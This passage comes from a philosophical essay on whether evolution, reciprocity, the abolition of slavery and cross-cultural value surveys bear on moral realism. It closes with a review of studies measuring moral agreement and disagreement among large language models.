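If they instead say yes, the obvious connection would be that our ancestors survived better if they could detect moral truths, just as they survived better if they could detect snakes. Street replies that biology offers a simpler explanation. People who believe they ought to feed their children tend to feed them, which helps the children survive. This explanation works whether or not the belief is true, and a similar one would explain the bees' moral beliefs.

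Enoch offers realists another way to connect our moral beliefs with moral truths. Survival is generally good, he suggests, and natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive, so it has pushed our moral beliefs roughly towards the truth without our detecting moral truths. Street objects that "survival is good" is itself one of the beliefs in question. Enoch could answer that we can't check any of our faculties without relying on some of them, since we use our eyes even to test our eyesight. But an intelligent bee could start from the belief that the hive's survival is good and conclude, by the same argument, that evolution had helped her to see her duty to kill her brothers.

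Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on our own attitudes, not that we should give up our moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from a debunking argument. If a man tells us about a new species of bird, and we then learn that he is a pathological liar, we stop believing in the bird rather than deciding that facts about it depend on what we think. The philosopher Richard Joyce, like Ruse, thinks evolution threatens moral beliefs themselves.

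### Lions behind the bushes

Debunkers usually assume that arithmetic is safe from their argument. One reason is Crisp's contrast between mathematics, which develops because of how things are, and morality, which serves human needs. Joyce gives the contrast an evolutionary basis, saying that we have no idea how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors reproduce unless it was true.

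An example seems to support him. Two of our ancestors are hiding behind some bushes when one lion appears on the left and another on the right. One ancestor believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and stays hidden. The other believes that 1 + 1 = 0, walks out, and is killed. It looks as if the first ancestor survived because 1 + 1 really is 2.

Clarke-Doane (2012) rejects this explanation in *Morality and Mathematics*. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, but the facts that mattered were about lions. There was a lion on the left and no other lion there, there was a lion on the right and no other lion there, and no lion was in both places. It follows by logic alone that there was a lion and another lion. As with Field's bowl of fruit, we can say all this without mentioning numbers.

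Suppose Field is right that numbers don't exist, so "1 + 1 = 2" is not literally true. There would still be a lion on each side, and the ancestor who believed the sum would still be the one who survived. Natural selection favoured the belief because of facts about lions, just as it favoured a belief in parental duty because of facts about children. Clarke-Doane concludes that if evolution creates a problem for moral realism, it creates the same problem for mathematical realism.

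Joyce replied that even an explanation in terms of logic presupposes that our ancestors' arithmetical beliefs were true. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, answers that he cannot see what this means, unless Joyce thinks that truths about numbers are just truths of logic. Joyce also said that arithmetic was only a passing illustration in his work. But the illustration matters a good deal, because he had written earlier that his argument would be absurd if it also showed that we are not justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2.

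Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raised a better objection in 2012 on PEA Soup, a philosophy blog. They argued that a logical fact about lions explains one escape from lions, but not why people who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 also did better with cliffs, berries and enemies. A general advantage seems to need a general explanation, and the obvious one is the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

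Clarke-Doane suggests several ways to make his explanation general. One uses second-order logic, which can make claims about all properties at once. For example, whatever F, G and H are, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H, and nothing is both G and H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. He concedes that philosophers often find our knowledge of second-order logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. Another uses a schema, a sentence with blanks that we can fill in with lions, cliffs or berries. He also mentions principles about parts and wholes.

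The schema seems to be enough. Natural selection acted through particular lions and particular cliffs, and once we have explained what happened in each case, there is no advantage left to explain. The objection may show that logic needs as much explaining as arithmetic, but not that numbers affected who survived.

Even so, Clarke-Doane's example helps show a difference between arithmetic and morality. Someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 will form true beliefs about how many lions there are, even if there are no numbers. Any species that has to keep track of separate dangers will need beliefs with the same practical content. The same is not true of the belief that parents ought to look after their children. The facts behind it are that neglected children die and that families without surviving children die out. Darwin's bees could accept both and still kill their brothers. So Crisp may be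 wrong that numbers shaped our arithmetical beliefs, but right that a different kind of life would have changed our moral beliefs much more than our arithmetical ones.

### Could we easily have believed something else?

Clarke-Doane now doubts that debunking arguments work against either moral or mathematical belief. In his 2015 paper he grants, for the sake of argument, that the truth of our arithmetical beliefs is part of the best explanation of why we hold them. This might help to justify the beliefs, he says, but it would not explain how they became reliable. Every truth of logic follows from any explanation, including the explanation of our beliefs about logic, but nobody thinks this trivial fact explains how humans became good at logic.

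He then asks how learning about the origin of our beliefs could undermine them, if it gives us no direct evidence that they are false. He tentatively suggests a principle called Modal Security. It implies that such information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt one of two things:

- that the beliefs are *sensitive*, meaning that we would not have held them if they had been false;
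- that they are *safe*, meaning that we could not easily have had false beliefs instead.

The debunker gains little by appealing to sensitivity. Most realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, so there is no possible situation in which they are false. If we try to imagine one anyway, we may find that we would still have held the same moral beliefs. But the same is true of many beliefs that nobody wants to give up. For example, if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed in chairs.

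If basic moral truths could not have been different, our moral beliefs are unsafe only if we could easily have had different beliefs. Suppose natural selection was bound to give us the beliefs we have, for reasons unconnected with their truth. Then we could not easily have had others, so if our beliefs are true, they are also safe. A more complete evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs can therefore weaken the debunking argument.

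Darwin's bees suggest that a moral species could have had other moral beliefs, but not that we could easily have had them. The last common ancestor of humans and bees lived more than 500 million years ago, so gorillas are a better comparison. Their ancestors separated from ours roughly ten million years ago, they often live in groups with one dominant male, and males sometimes kill infants fathered by a rival. If our ancestors had lived like that, it is easy to imagine that we would have different beliefs about marriage, inheritance and stepchildren, but harder to imagine that we would think our own pain didn't matter. Some moral beliefs are therefore probably much safer than others, in the sense that we could less easily have believed otherwise.

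Mogensen thinks recent debunkers have focused on the wrong problem, and that the Victorians were right to worry about accidents of ancestry. He compares our moral outlook to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tail fins and fish have vertical ones, though neither kind is better for life in the sea. Whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and natural selection adapted that movement for swimming. Natural selection explains why whales have tail fins, but we also need this history to explain why the fins are horizontal.

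If our moral intuitions depend on our evolutionary history, creatures with a different history would have different intuitions. Mogensen argues that the real question is then how we should respond to disagreement. We can't dismiss the other creatures' intuitions merely because they are not ours.

It is unclear how much weight to give to creatures who don't exist. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, an essay on Williams, Srinivasan notes that counting every possible rival view seems too strict. We can imagine a future theory that replaces Einstein's physics, but that doesn't mean we should give up Einstein's now. Yet it also seems too lax to count only rivals that people have actually held. If we can imagine Martians with a coherent ethics that routinely sacrifices one person for the sake of many, that seems to challenge our conviction that such an ethics is repugnant.

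Physicists know that any rival to Einstein's theory would have to account for the same observations. If Minsky is right that counting has no simple alternatives, no species could easily have had a different arithmetic, whatever natural selection favoured. Disputed axioms are a harder case, though a pluralist can say that other axioms would also have been true. The bees' morality, by contrast, does not have to account for any observations that we share with them, and it is not much more complicated than ours.

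### Reciprocity and the chance of meeting again

The case for moral convergence looks stronger for behavior between strangers than for behavior within families. How an animal should treat its brothers depends on its chromosomes, but unrelated creatures face much the same problem everywhere when they deal with each other.

Two traders, for example, exchange sealed sacks, which each can fill with grain or sand. If both send grain, each gains 3. If both send sand, each gains 1 from keeping some grain. If one sends sand and the other grain, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So two traders who will never meet again will both cheat, though each would gain more if both were honest.

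Suppose instead that after every exchange there is a chance p that they will trade again. Each trader adopts a simple policy: be honest until the other one cheats, and then cheat for ever. If both stay honest, each can expect a total of

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)

A trader who cheats now gets 5 at once, and then 1 in every later exchange:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Honesty pays at least as well if 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so

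p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Chance of another exchange | Expected total from honesty | Expected total from cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the traders' bodies, senses or ancestry. They only need to recognise each other, remember what happened, and gain from cooperating. Forgiving policies can work too. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same four payoffs in two computer tournaments around 1980. "Tit for tat", a program that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, won both.

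We might therefore expect aliens who deal with one another repeatedly to have something like promises, gratitude and resentment of cheats. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* proposes testing what we share with aliens by asking about telling the truth and keeping promises rather than about the value of pi. It suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

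The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar comparison with arithmetic in "The Moral Instinct", a 2008 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. Humans are born with a rough sense of number, and once they reason about it, they have to accept that 2 + 2 = 4. He suggested that we may likewise be born with a rough moral sense, and that reasoning leads us from there to some conclusions and not others. He pointed to two facts that could guide this reasoning. Creatures often gain more by cooperating than by fighting, and nobody can persuade others to respect his interests merely by pointing out that they are his.

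### Useful habits and moral truths

The traders' calculation is as sound as any other mathematics, and alien mathematicians would get the same answer. But it shows when honesty benefits a trader, not whether honesty is right. If two cheats could gain 2 each from an exchange instead of 1, honesty would benefit a trader only when the chance of another exchange was at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67, and we should expect less of it. If only the moral truth were somehow different, and the payoffs kept their original values, we should expect as much honesty as before. So the payoffs explain the agreement, and Street could accept every step of the argument.

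Reciprocity also allows many different arrangements, some fair and some exploitative, whereas 2 + 2 has only one answer. Two traders who always cheat have no reason to stop, because whoever tried honesty alone would get 0 instead of 1. Or suppose that the chance of another exchange is 0.9, and that one trader always sends grain while the other sends sand every second time. The honest trader averages 1.5 per exchange and the other averages 4. If both expect any departure from this pattern to lead to permanent cheating, both will keep to it, since even the honest trader would then get only 1 per exchange.

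A realist could reply that fairness is keeping to terms that benefit everybody, so facts about payoffs are moral facts. Even if we set aside the exploited trader, this makes morality depend on whether each party has something to offer or threaten. If the weaker trader can't retaliate, the stronger one can take 5 every time instead of 3, and a greater chance of meeting again only makes cheating more profitable. In 1751 Hume imagined creatures among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but would not owe them justice.

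Farm animals and people not yet born are in roughly this position, as are the hive's drones, which have no stings and by autumn have nothing to offer the workers. Bystanders can punish those who mistreat the weak, but only if they already care about the weak. Pinker's point about persuasion stops the strong from claiming special treatment just for being themselves, but not from claiming it for being strong, because the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't show that strength is irrelevant.

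## The abolition of slavery: can moral truth explain agreement?

For most of recorded history, respected authorities saw little wrong with slavery. Aristotle approved of wars to capture slaves, and the Book of Exodus contains rules about how severely an owner may beat slaves. Yet no country's law now allows one person to own another. Slaves usually had far less power than their owners, so calculations of mutual advantage like the traders' give little reason to expect anyone to free them. If moral truth has ever brought people into agreement, abolition is probably the best place to look for it.

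Slavery has continued after the end of the laws that permitted it. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. But the people who profit from it now hide it or call it something else, and hardly anyone defends slavery in public.

### How independent were the abolitions?

| Year | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1794 | French colonies | France abolished slavery after a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 |
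| 1804 | Haiti | Former slaves in Saint-Domingue defeated Napoleon's army and founded a state without slavery |
| 1833 | British Empire | Parliament voted to end slavery in most colonies and to pay the owners £20 million |
| 1846 | Tunisia | The ruler, Ahmad Bey, abolished slavery |
| 1848 | French colonies | France abolished slavery again |
| 1865 | United States | The Thirteenth Amendment followed a civil war |
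| 1888 | Brazil | Parliament acted after mass escapes from plantations |
| 1905 | Siam | King Chulalongkorn completed a gradual abolition |
| 1942 | Ethiopia | Haile Selassie abolished slavery after British troops helped him regain his throne |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia | The government acted under American pressure |
| 1981 | Mauritania | The last country to abolish slavery did so |

These were not eleven independent discoveries. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades pressing other governments to follow. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and within months Brazil had passed an effective ban on imports. In 1873 the sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market under threat of a British blockade. Ethiopia promised to suppress slavery in 1923 so that it could join the League of Nations. A ruler can make such concessions without coming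 to believe that slavery is wrong. Colonial governments also imposed abolition on much of Africa and Asia, often slowly, so abolition in dozens of present-day countries resulted from decisions made in London and Paris.

Campaigners who did change their minds often persuaded one another. Quakers in Pennsylvania and England exchanged letters and pamphlets, and the French abolitionist society of 1788 modeled itself on a London committee. The world's abolitions probably had even fewer independent origins than Perrin's thirteen measurements of Avogadro's number, which relied on only about six separate physical effects.

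Korea is a more independent case. In 1801, when the country had very little contact with Europe, its government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves. Confucian scholars had criticised hereditary slavery, but the system was also bringing in less and less because so many slaves had run away. Private owners kept theirs until 1894, when a reforming government that Japan had helped to install ended slavery.

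Slaves rebelled in unconnected societies, such as Roman Italy, where Spartacus led a revolt in 73 BC, and southern Iraq, where a revolt began in 869. These revolts don't show that independent reasoners agreed that slavery was wrong, because people can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery itself. The rebels in Iraq, for example, took slaves of their own.

### Wiggins: "nothing else to think"

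Conquest and imitation may explain how abolition spread, but not why people who consider the matter freely today still condemn slavery. The British philosopher David Wiggins proposed an explanation in 1990 that was meant to cover arithmetic as well. Applied to 7 + 5 = 12, it runs roughly like this:

1. The rules for adding lead from 7 and 5 to 12, and to no other number.
2. So for anyone who understands the question and follows the rules, there is nothing else to think but that 7 + 5 = 12.
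3. The people who agree on 12 do understand the question and have followed the rules.
4. So they agree that 7 + 5 = 12 because there is nothing else to think.

Wiggins calls an explanation like this vindicatory, because it shows that people are right in the course of showing why they agree.

Wiggins thought the wrongness of slavery might have the same kind of explanation, with a set of considerations in place of the rules for adding. Slavery turns people into property and tools, lets owners sell children away from their parents, depends on violence, and gives its victims no say. Wiggins suggests that once someone has taken all this in, there is nothing else to think but that slavery is unjust and insupportable. People could avoid this conclusion only by giving up the attempt to judge from a point of view they can share with others.

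However, intelligent people did think something else. In 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good". Wiggins could fairly say that Calhoun had false beliefs about race and ignored how slavery looked to the slaves. But when somebody gets a sum wrong, we can point to the step that broke a rule they accept. Calhoun also believed that every civilised society has one class living off the labour of another, and that this was acceptable. It is unclear which of his own rules he broke by accepting it.

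Even if the explanation works for humans, it may not extend to other beings. Etinson's *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and Des Cannibales* points out that Wiggins defends objective moral truth while holding, like Hume, that moral properties are in some basic way products of human attitudes. Beings with different attitudes, such as Darwin's bees, might therefore not be compelled to reach the same moral conclusions.

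### Williams's reply

Williams's reply to Wiggins in "Truth in Ethics" (1995) depends on what counts as "something else". People who ask whether slavery is just may have only one answer to give. But people can also fail to ask the question, or think about slavery in other terms.

Williams had described a society like this in *Shame and Necessity* (1993). He argued that most ancient Greeks did not believe slavery was just. They thought becoming a slave was a catastrophe and a matter of bad luck. They also thought civilised life was impossible without slaves, so they hardly considered whether slavery was just. Aristotle was unusual in trying to prove that it was.

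In "Truth in Ethics" Williams also argued that the idea of knowledge is useful partly because we need to recognise reliable informants. Some people are good at telling whether a remark was cruel or an act treacherous, and others can sensibly rely on them. But Williams thought nobody had comparable expertise in what is simply right. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, connects this point with Williams's earlier argument about thick and thin concepts.

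Wiggins could fairly object that the Greeks were wrong to think slavery necessary, since many societies have managed without slaves. But then much of the later agreement is due to an economic discovery. Once people could see that farms and cities worked without slaves, they lost their best excuse for not asking whether slavery was just.

### Harman's burning cat and Sturgeon's answer

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a more general doubt about moral explanations in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thinks so, we mention both her training and the proton. A passer-by sees some children set fire to a cat and thinks at once that this is wrong. To explain this thought, we need the fire, the cat, and the passer-by's upbringing and feelings, but we don't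 seem to need to assume also that the act really is wrong.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) with a test like the one for atoms, asking what the passer-by would have thought if the act had not been wrong. For that, the act would have to differ in some other way, perhaps because the cat was already dead and the children were cremating it. The passer-by would not have thought that act wrong, so the thought does depend on the wrongness.

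This test is too easy to pass. Someone who believes that Zeus hates cruelty to cats can say that if the act had not offended Zeus, it would not have been cruel, and the passer-by would not have objected to it. The appeal to Zeus passes the test even though Zeus explains nothing. Sturgeon replies that every test, including the physicist's, relies on background beliefs, and that we may use our moral beliefs as the physicist uses her theory of protons. That is reasonable for someone who already accepts moral explanations, but it gives Harman no reason to accept them.

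Sturgeon also used slavery as an example. Slavery is very old, but the first large movements against it arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. Some historians explained this by saying that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier forms, and worse than slavery in Latin America. "Worse" looks like a moral term that helps explain a historical event. But historians who make this comparison cite death rates, the chance of gaining freedom, and whether children inherited their parents' status, and they can explain the movements with those facts. Other historians have used the same sort of evidence to dispute the comparison with Latin America.

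### Cohen: did injustice weaken slavery?

*The arc of the moral universe* (Cohen, 1997) develops the idea that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. The title comes from a saying Martin Luther King made famous, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice.

Cohen argues that slaves have interests in their material welfare, in running their own lives and in having others recognise their worth. Slavery is unjust because it conflicts with these interests so badly that slaves could never freely agree to it. The same conflict makes slavery fragile. Slaves work slowly, run away, revolt and join their masters' enemies, so a slave society must spend heavily on force and is vulnerable in wartime. In the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, most of them former slaves. Cohen claims only that injustice was one of the causes of abolition.

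The history is convincing, but the argument's explanation of why slavery collapsed relies on suffering, frustrated interests and resistance, not on injustice. Someone who thought that nothing is really unjust could accept the whole explanation.

Cohen's defenders might appeal to Putnam's example of a square peg an inch across, which won't go into a round hole an inch across. The peg's shape explains this better than a list of its atoms would. "Unjust" might likewise pick out what whippings, unpaid labour and the sale of children have in common, which a list of separate grievances would leave out.

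But the peg's shape has the same effect whether the peg is wood or steel, while an institution's injustice is a much poorer guide to whether it will last. Slavery in Athens was unjust too, and it lasted for centuries. In 1861 American slaveholders fought as hard to keep slavery as many slaves did to escape it, because their interests were also at stake. If factory farming is unjust, pigs still cannot revolt against it. To predict whether an institution will last, we need to know whose interests it frustrates and how much power they have.

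The *belief* that the slave trade was unjust helped to end it. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade, and few of them had anything to gain. Harman would ask what explains their belief. Many of them had seen a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people packed side by side on its decks. If the decks had been roomy and the passengers free, fewer people would have signed. It is much harder to say what would have changed if the facts about the ship had been the same and only the moral truth had been different.

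The philosopher Crispin Wright offers a way to generalise the point. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, a paper with the same title as Williams's, notes that the wish to compare ethics unfavourably with mathematics and science is probably as old as moral philosophy. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), he had suggested that one way to make such comparisons is to ask how many kinds of things the facts in a subject help to explain besides our beliefs about them. The wetness of some rocks explains why people believe they are wet, but also why people slip on them and why lichen grows there. Wright doubted that moral facts explain anything comparable. Cohen's account is the best attempt to show that they do, but frustrated interests seem to provide the whole explanation in it.

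### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Even if injustice does little to explain one abolition, it might help to explain a larger pattern. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) calls an outlook liberal if it recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Huemer argues that societies across the world have been moving towards this outlook for centuries in their views on slavery, torture, war, women's votes, segregation, democracy and empire. The European murder rate, for example, fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

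Genes can't explain such quick changes, since no gene for racism disappeared in the 1960s when the United States ended its segregation laws. Culture explains why a particular child grows up opposed to slavery, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Each change might have its own economic explanation, but then it would be a coincidence that they all fit one coherent outlook. Huemer concludes that people have become more liberal because liberalism is true.

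On this account nobody has to see the whole moral truth at once. Some people are a little less biased than those around them, and they tend to be writers, teachers and leaders with more than average influence. They move their society a short distance, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists, which later reformers did. Applied to slavery, the explanation has five steps:

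1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery explains abolition by making it predictable, and he doesn't claim that injustice is itself a cause. But a falling barometer makes a storm predictable without explaining it. The first step of his explanation also assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. His account of the reformers would work just as well if certain values appealed more to educated and influential people, whether or not those values were true.

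Huemer replies with a parity argument that mathematical beliefs can be reliable even though mathematical facts don't cause anything either. This is correct but limited. If Minsky is right, ordinary counting has no simple rivals, whereas the long history of slave societies suggests that liberalism has had many.

### Self-interest, security and wealth

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) tries to explain the liberal trend without appealing to coincidence or moral truth. Cofnas argues that most people dislike being abused by those above them and push back when they can. Some anthropologists think that early humans lived under dominant males, that hunter-gatherers overthrew them and enforced equality at least among men, and that farming brought hierarchy back. If so, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement. As societies grow safer and richer, people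 also see less violence and become more sensitive to it, which makes them more liberal.

Self-interest can explain the many cases in which women, colonised peoples and Black Americans won rights by fighting for them. It explains the British petitioners poorly, and it can't explain growing concern for animals, which don't campaign for themselves. Cofnas has to appeal to empathy in those cases, and argues that natural selection explains our empathy without any appeal to moral truth. The coincidence that troubles Huemer is also less striking than it looks, because the movements influenced one another. For example, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, spoke for women's right to vote at Seneca Falls in 1848.

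Wealth is another rival explanation. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rising incomes explain changes in values much better than slow learning of moral truth does. This is hard to test because Western influence often arrived along with wealth. Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard (2025), in *Literary Fiction Indicates Early Modernization in China Prior to Western Influence*, avoided the problem by going further back. They counted words connected with nine values in summaries of 3,496 works of Chinese fiction. Romantic love, friendship, open-mindedness and cooperation became more prominent in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when China was growing richer and few Chinese readers knew anything of Western ideas. These values became less prominent in the nineteenth century, as the economy declined, and later recovered.

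The recent rise is partly a result of the method, because Zhong and colleagues classed a value as modern only if it had become more common since 1978. That criterion does not account for the earlier rise and fall, which is what the wealth explanation would predict. Huemer allows for setbacks but has no particular reason to expect them when incomes fall. Still, love stories are only distantly related to moral equality, and Chinese law permitted slavery throughout the earlier boom.

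These explanations do not rule out moral truth, but they show that agreement can have causes unrelated to good reasons. Hassan (2019) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that realists who appeal to past agreement therefore need a real history of morality to show that people came to agree for the right reasons.

### Are values converging at all?

Huemer and Cofnas disagree about why values are converging, but there is some evidence that values aren't converging. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) draws on a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, who used the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. They took the 40 value questions that appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022, with answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely the averages were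 spread.

The spread in values grew by 28% across the 40 questions, whereas convergence should have shrunk it. It grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience and by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The survey has added countries over the years, but the pattern held among countries that took part throughout the same rounds. Neighbouring countries grew more alike, while the largest differences emerged between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on questions about tolerance and personal freedom.

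Two societies' values can move in the same direction and still diverge. Over roughly two decades from 2000, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more liberal, as Huemer would expect, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Huemer could treat this divergence as a stage in a longer process. If ten countries all permit slavery and abolish it one by one, disagreement among them peaks when five have abolished it and disappears when all ten have. Someone who studied only the first half would report growing disagreement. Forty years is short compared with the history of abolition, and the survey questions don't cover slavery. But this defence makes Huemer's theory hard to test, because the theory then fits both convergence and divergence. The defence is also hard to reconcile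 with the claim that the liberal trend has been speeding up for fifty years and affects almost every country.

Talhelm suggests that wealth sometimes helps each culture develop further in its own direction. Rice farming in China required villages to share irrigation and labour, and regions that grew rice tend to be more collectivist than regions that grew wheat. Talhelm measured collectivism by indicators such as divorce rates and three-generation households. Between 1982 and 2020, as China's income per person rose from about $100 to about $10,000, the correlation between a province's rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Only the later correlation is statistically significant, but that doesn't by itself establish that the correlation grew. The indicators also measure how people live, not their moral beliefs. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that getting richer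 made the regions more alike.

### Does realism predict agreement?

These results would worry a moral realist only if realism implies that people will eventually agree. Many philosophers have thought it does, at least for people who are rational and know all the relevant non-moral facts. Hassan lists Mackie, Williams, Wright, Scanlon and Parfit among those who accept that disagreement that persists among such people would count against realism.

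McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that the only convergence claims realists have to accept are trivial ones, such as the claim that people who knew all the moral truths would agree about them. Realism is a view about what is true, and predicting that anyone will discover it requires a further assumption about human abilities. There was a definite number of fish in the Atlantic on the day Columbus sailed, but nobody expects historians to converge on it. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, similarly concludes that disagreement in itself has almost no weight against moral realism.

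If McGrath is right, the disagreement found in the World Values Survey doesn't count against realism, but abolition also gives realism less support. Suppose someone thinks worldwide agreement about slavery is twice as likely if realism is true as if it is false. Seeing the agreement should then double her odds on realism. If she thinks realism makes the agreement no more likely, her odds should not change. Huemer can restore the prediction of agreement by adding that humans are fairly good at detecting moral truth, but persistent disagreement would then count against that combination of views.

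Realists who expect no agreement also have to explain what makes two communities' moral words refer to the same thing. *Normative realism* examines whether they can do so without assuming that speakers would agree under ideal conditions. Suppose a society of slaveholders and a society of abolitionists would never agree, however much they learned and however carefully they reasoned. The slaveholders may be wrong about justice, or, like the alien at the lever, they may be talking about something other than justice.

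## Moral agreement and disagreement among language models

Darwin and Clarke-Doane had to imagine moral bees and aliens because no nonhuman reasoner could answer moral questions. Language models can, and researchers have now asked them well over a million. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will share moral values. Agreement among models from rival companies might then seem to support moral realism, and disagreement to count against it.

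### Signs of growing agreement

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models that did better on a standard test of general knowledge had more similar preferences. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, swapping the order in case a model favoured whichever came first. From the choices they calculated each model's utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. They compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists match in proportion and 0 when they are unrelated.

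Many of these choices, such as those about receiving a parrot, are not moral ones. Some of the preferences are also implausible as moral truths. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A more recent study, *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), asked only moral questions. It tested ten models from nine companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models. In each trial, a model read about two past acts by each of two people and chose the morally better person. The acts ranged from heroic ones, comparable to running into a burning building to save a stranger, to cruel ones, comparable to poisoning a neighbour's dog. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by whom they beat.

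Across 160 of these imaginary people, the ratings from ten of the models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.90. The eleventh model, which was older and much smaller, had an average correlation of only 0.77 with the other ten.

Much of this agreement is easy to reach, because anyone who can tell very good people from very bad ones will produce roughly the same ranking. The agreement is more revealing in five harder comparisons, where one person had done something extremely good and something slightly wrong, and the other had done two slightly good things. All ten models rated the same person higher in each comparison, while the 25 human participants were divided, with majorities of 56% to 72%.

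### Signs of disagreement

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 scenarios and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. For example, they all answered that it is permissible to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one. Their verdicts differed on the other 21, which included pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, torturing someone to find a ticking bomb, and editing the genes of future children.

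Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 for all 100 scenarios and 0.08 for the 21 disputed ones. The second figure is low partly because Madur selected those scenarios for the models' disagreement, but moral philosophers also dispute most of them.

Models agreed on Zhang's hard cases and split on Madur's, but Zhang and colleagues asked them to rank people, while Madur asked them to draw a line between permissible and wrong. Two models can agree that pushing the man is worse than pulling the lever and better than murder for money, yet disagree about whether it is permissible. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers 18 dilemmas and ten models from three companies, also reports that models mostly rank the dilemmas in a similar order. A model that departs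 from the usual order does so consistently, however the question is worded.

Kirgis (2025) found less agreement in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a sample of Americans. One description was of a student copying a classmate's answers, and another of an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models tended to be harsher than the Americans about cruelty and unfairness and more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The models' ratings also clustered by company.

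Kirgis concludes that more capable models differ more both from one another and from people, although the results mostly show the growing distance from people. That distance is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, because models that all move away from the average American in the same direction can become more like one another.

The two studies also measure different things. Suppose model A rates three acts 1, 2 and 3, and model B rates them 2, 3 and 4. Their ratings correlate perfectly and have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. But B is one point harsher about every act, which would count as a large difference on Kirgis's scale.

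### Verdicts and reasons

Models might also agree on verdicts for different reasons, or share reasons and reach different verdicts. There is some evidence of both.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave moral questions to 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of questions, they scored the models out of 1 on how well they matched answers from native speakers of each language. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The best model's reasoning varied less across languages. The researchers found that its explanations appealed mainly to the consequences of acts in every language except Hindi, where they appealed more to duties.

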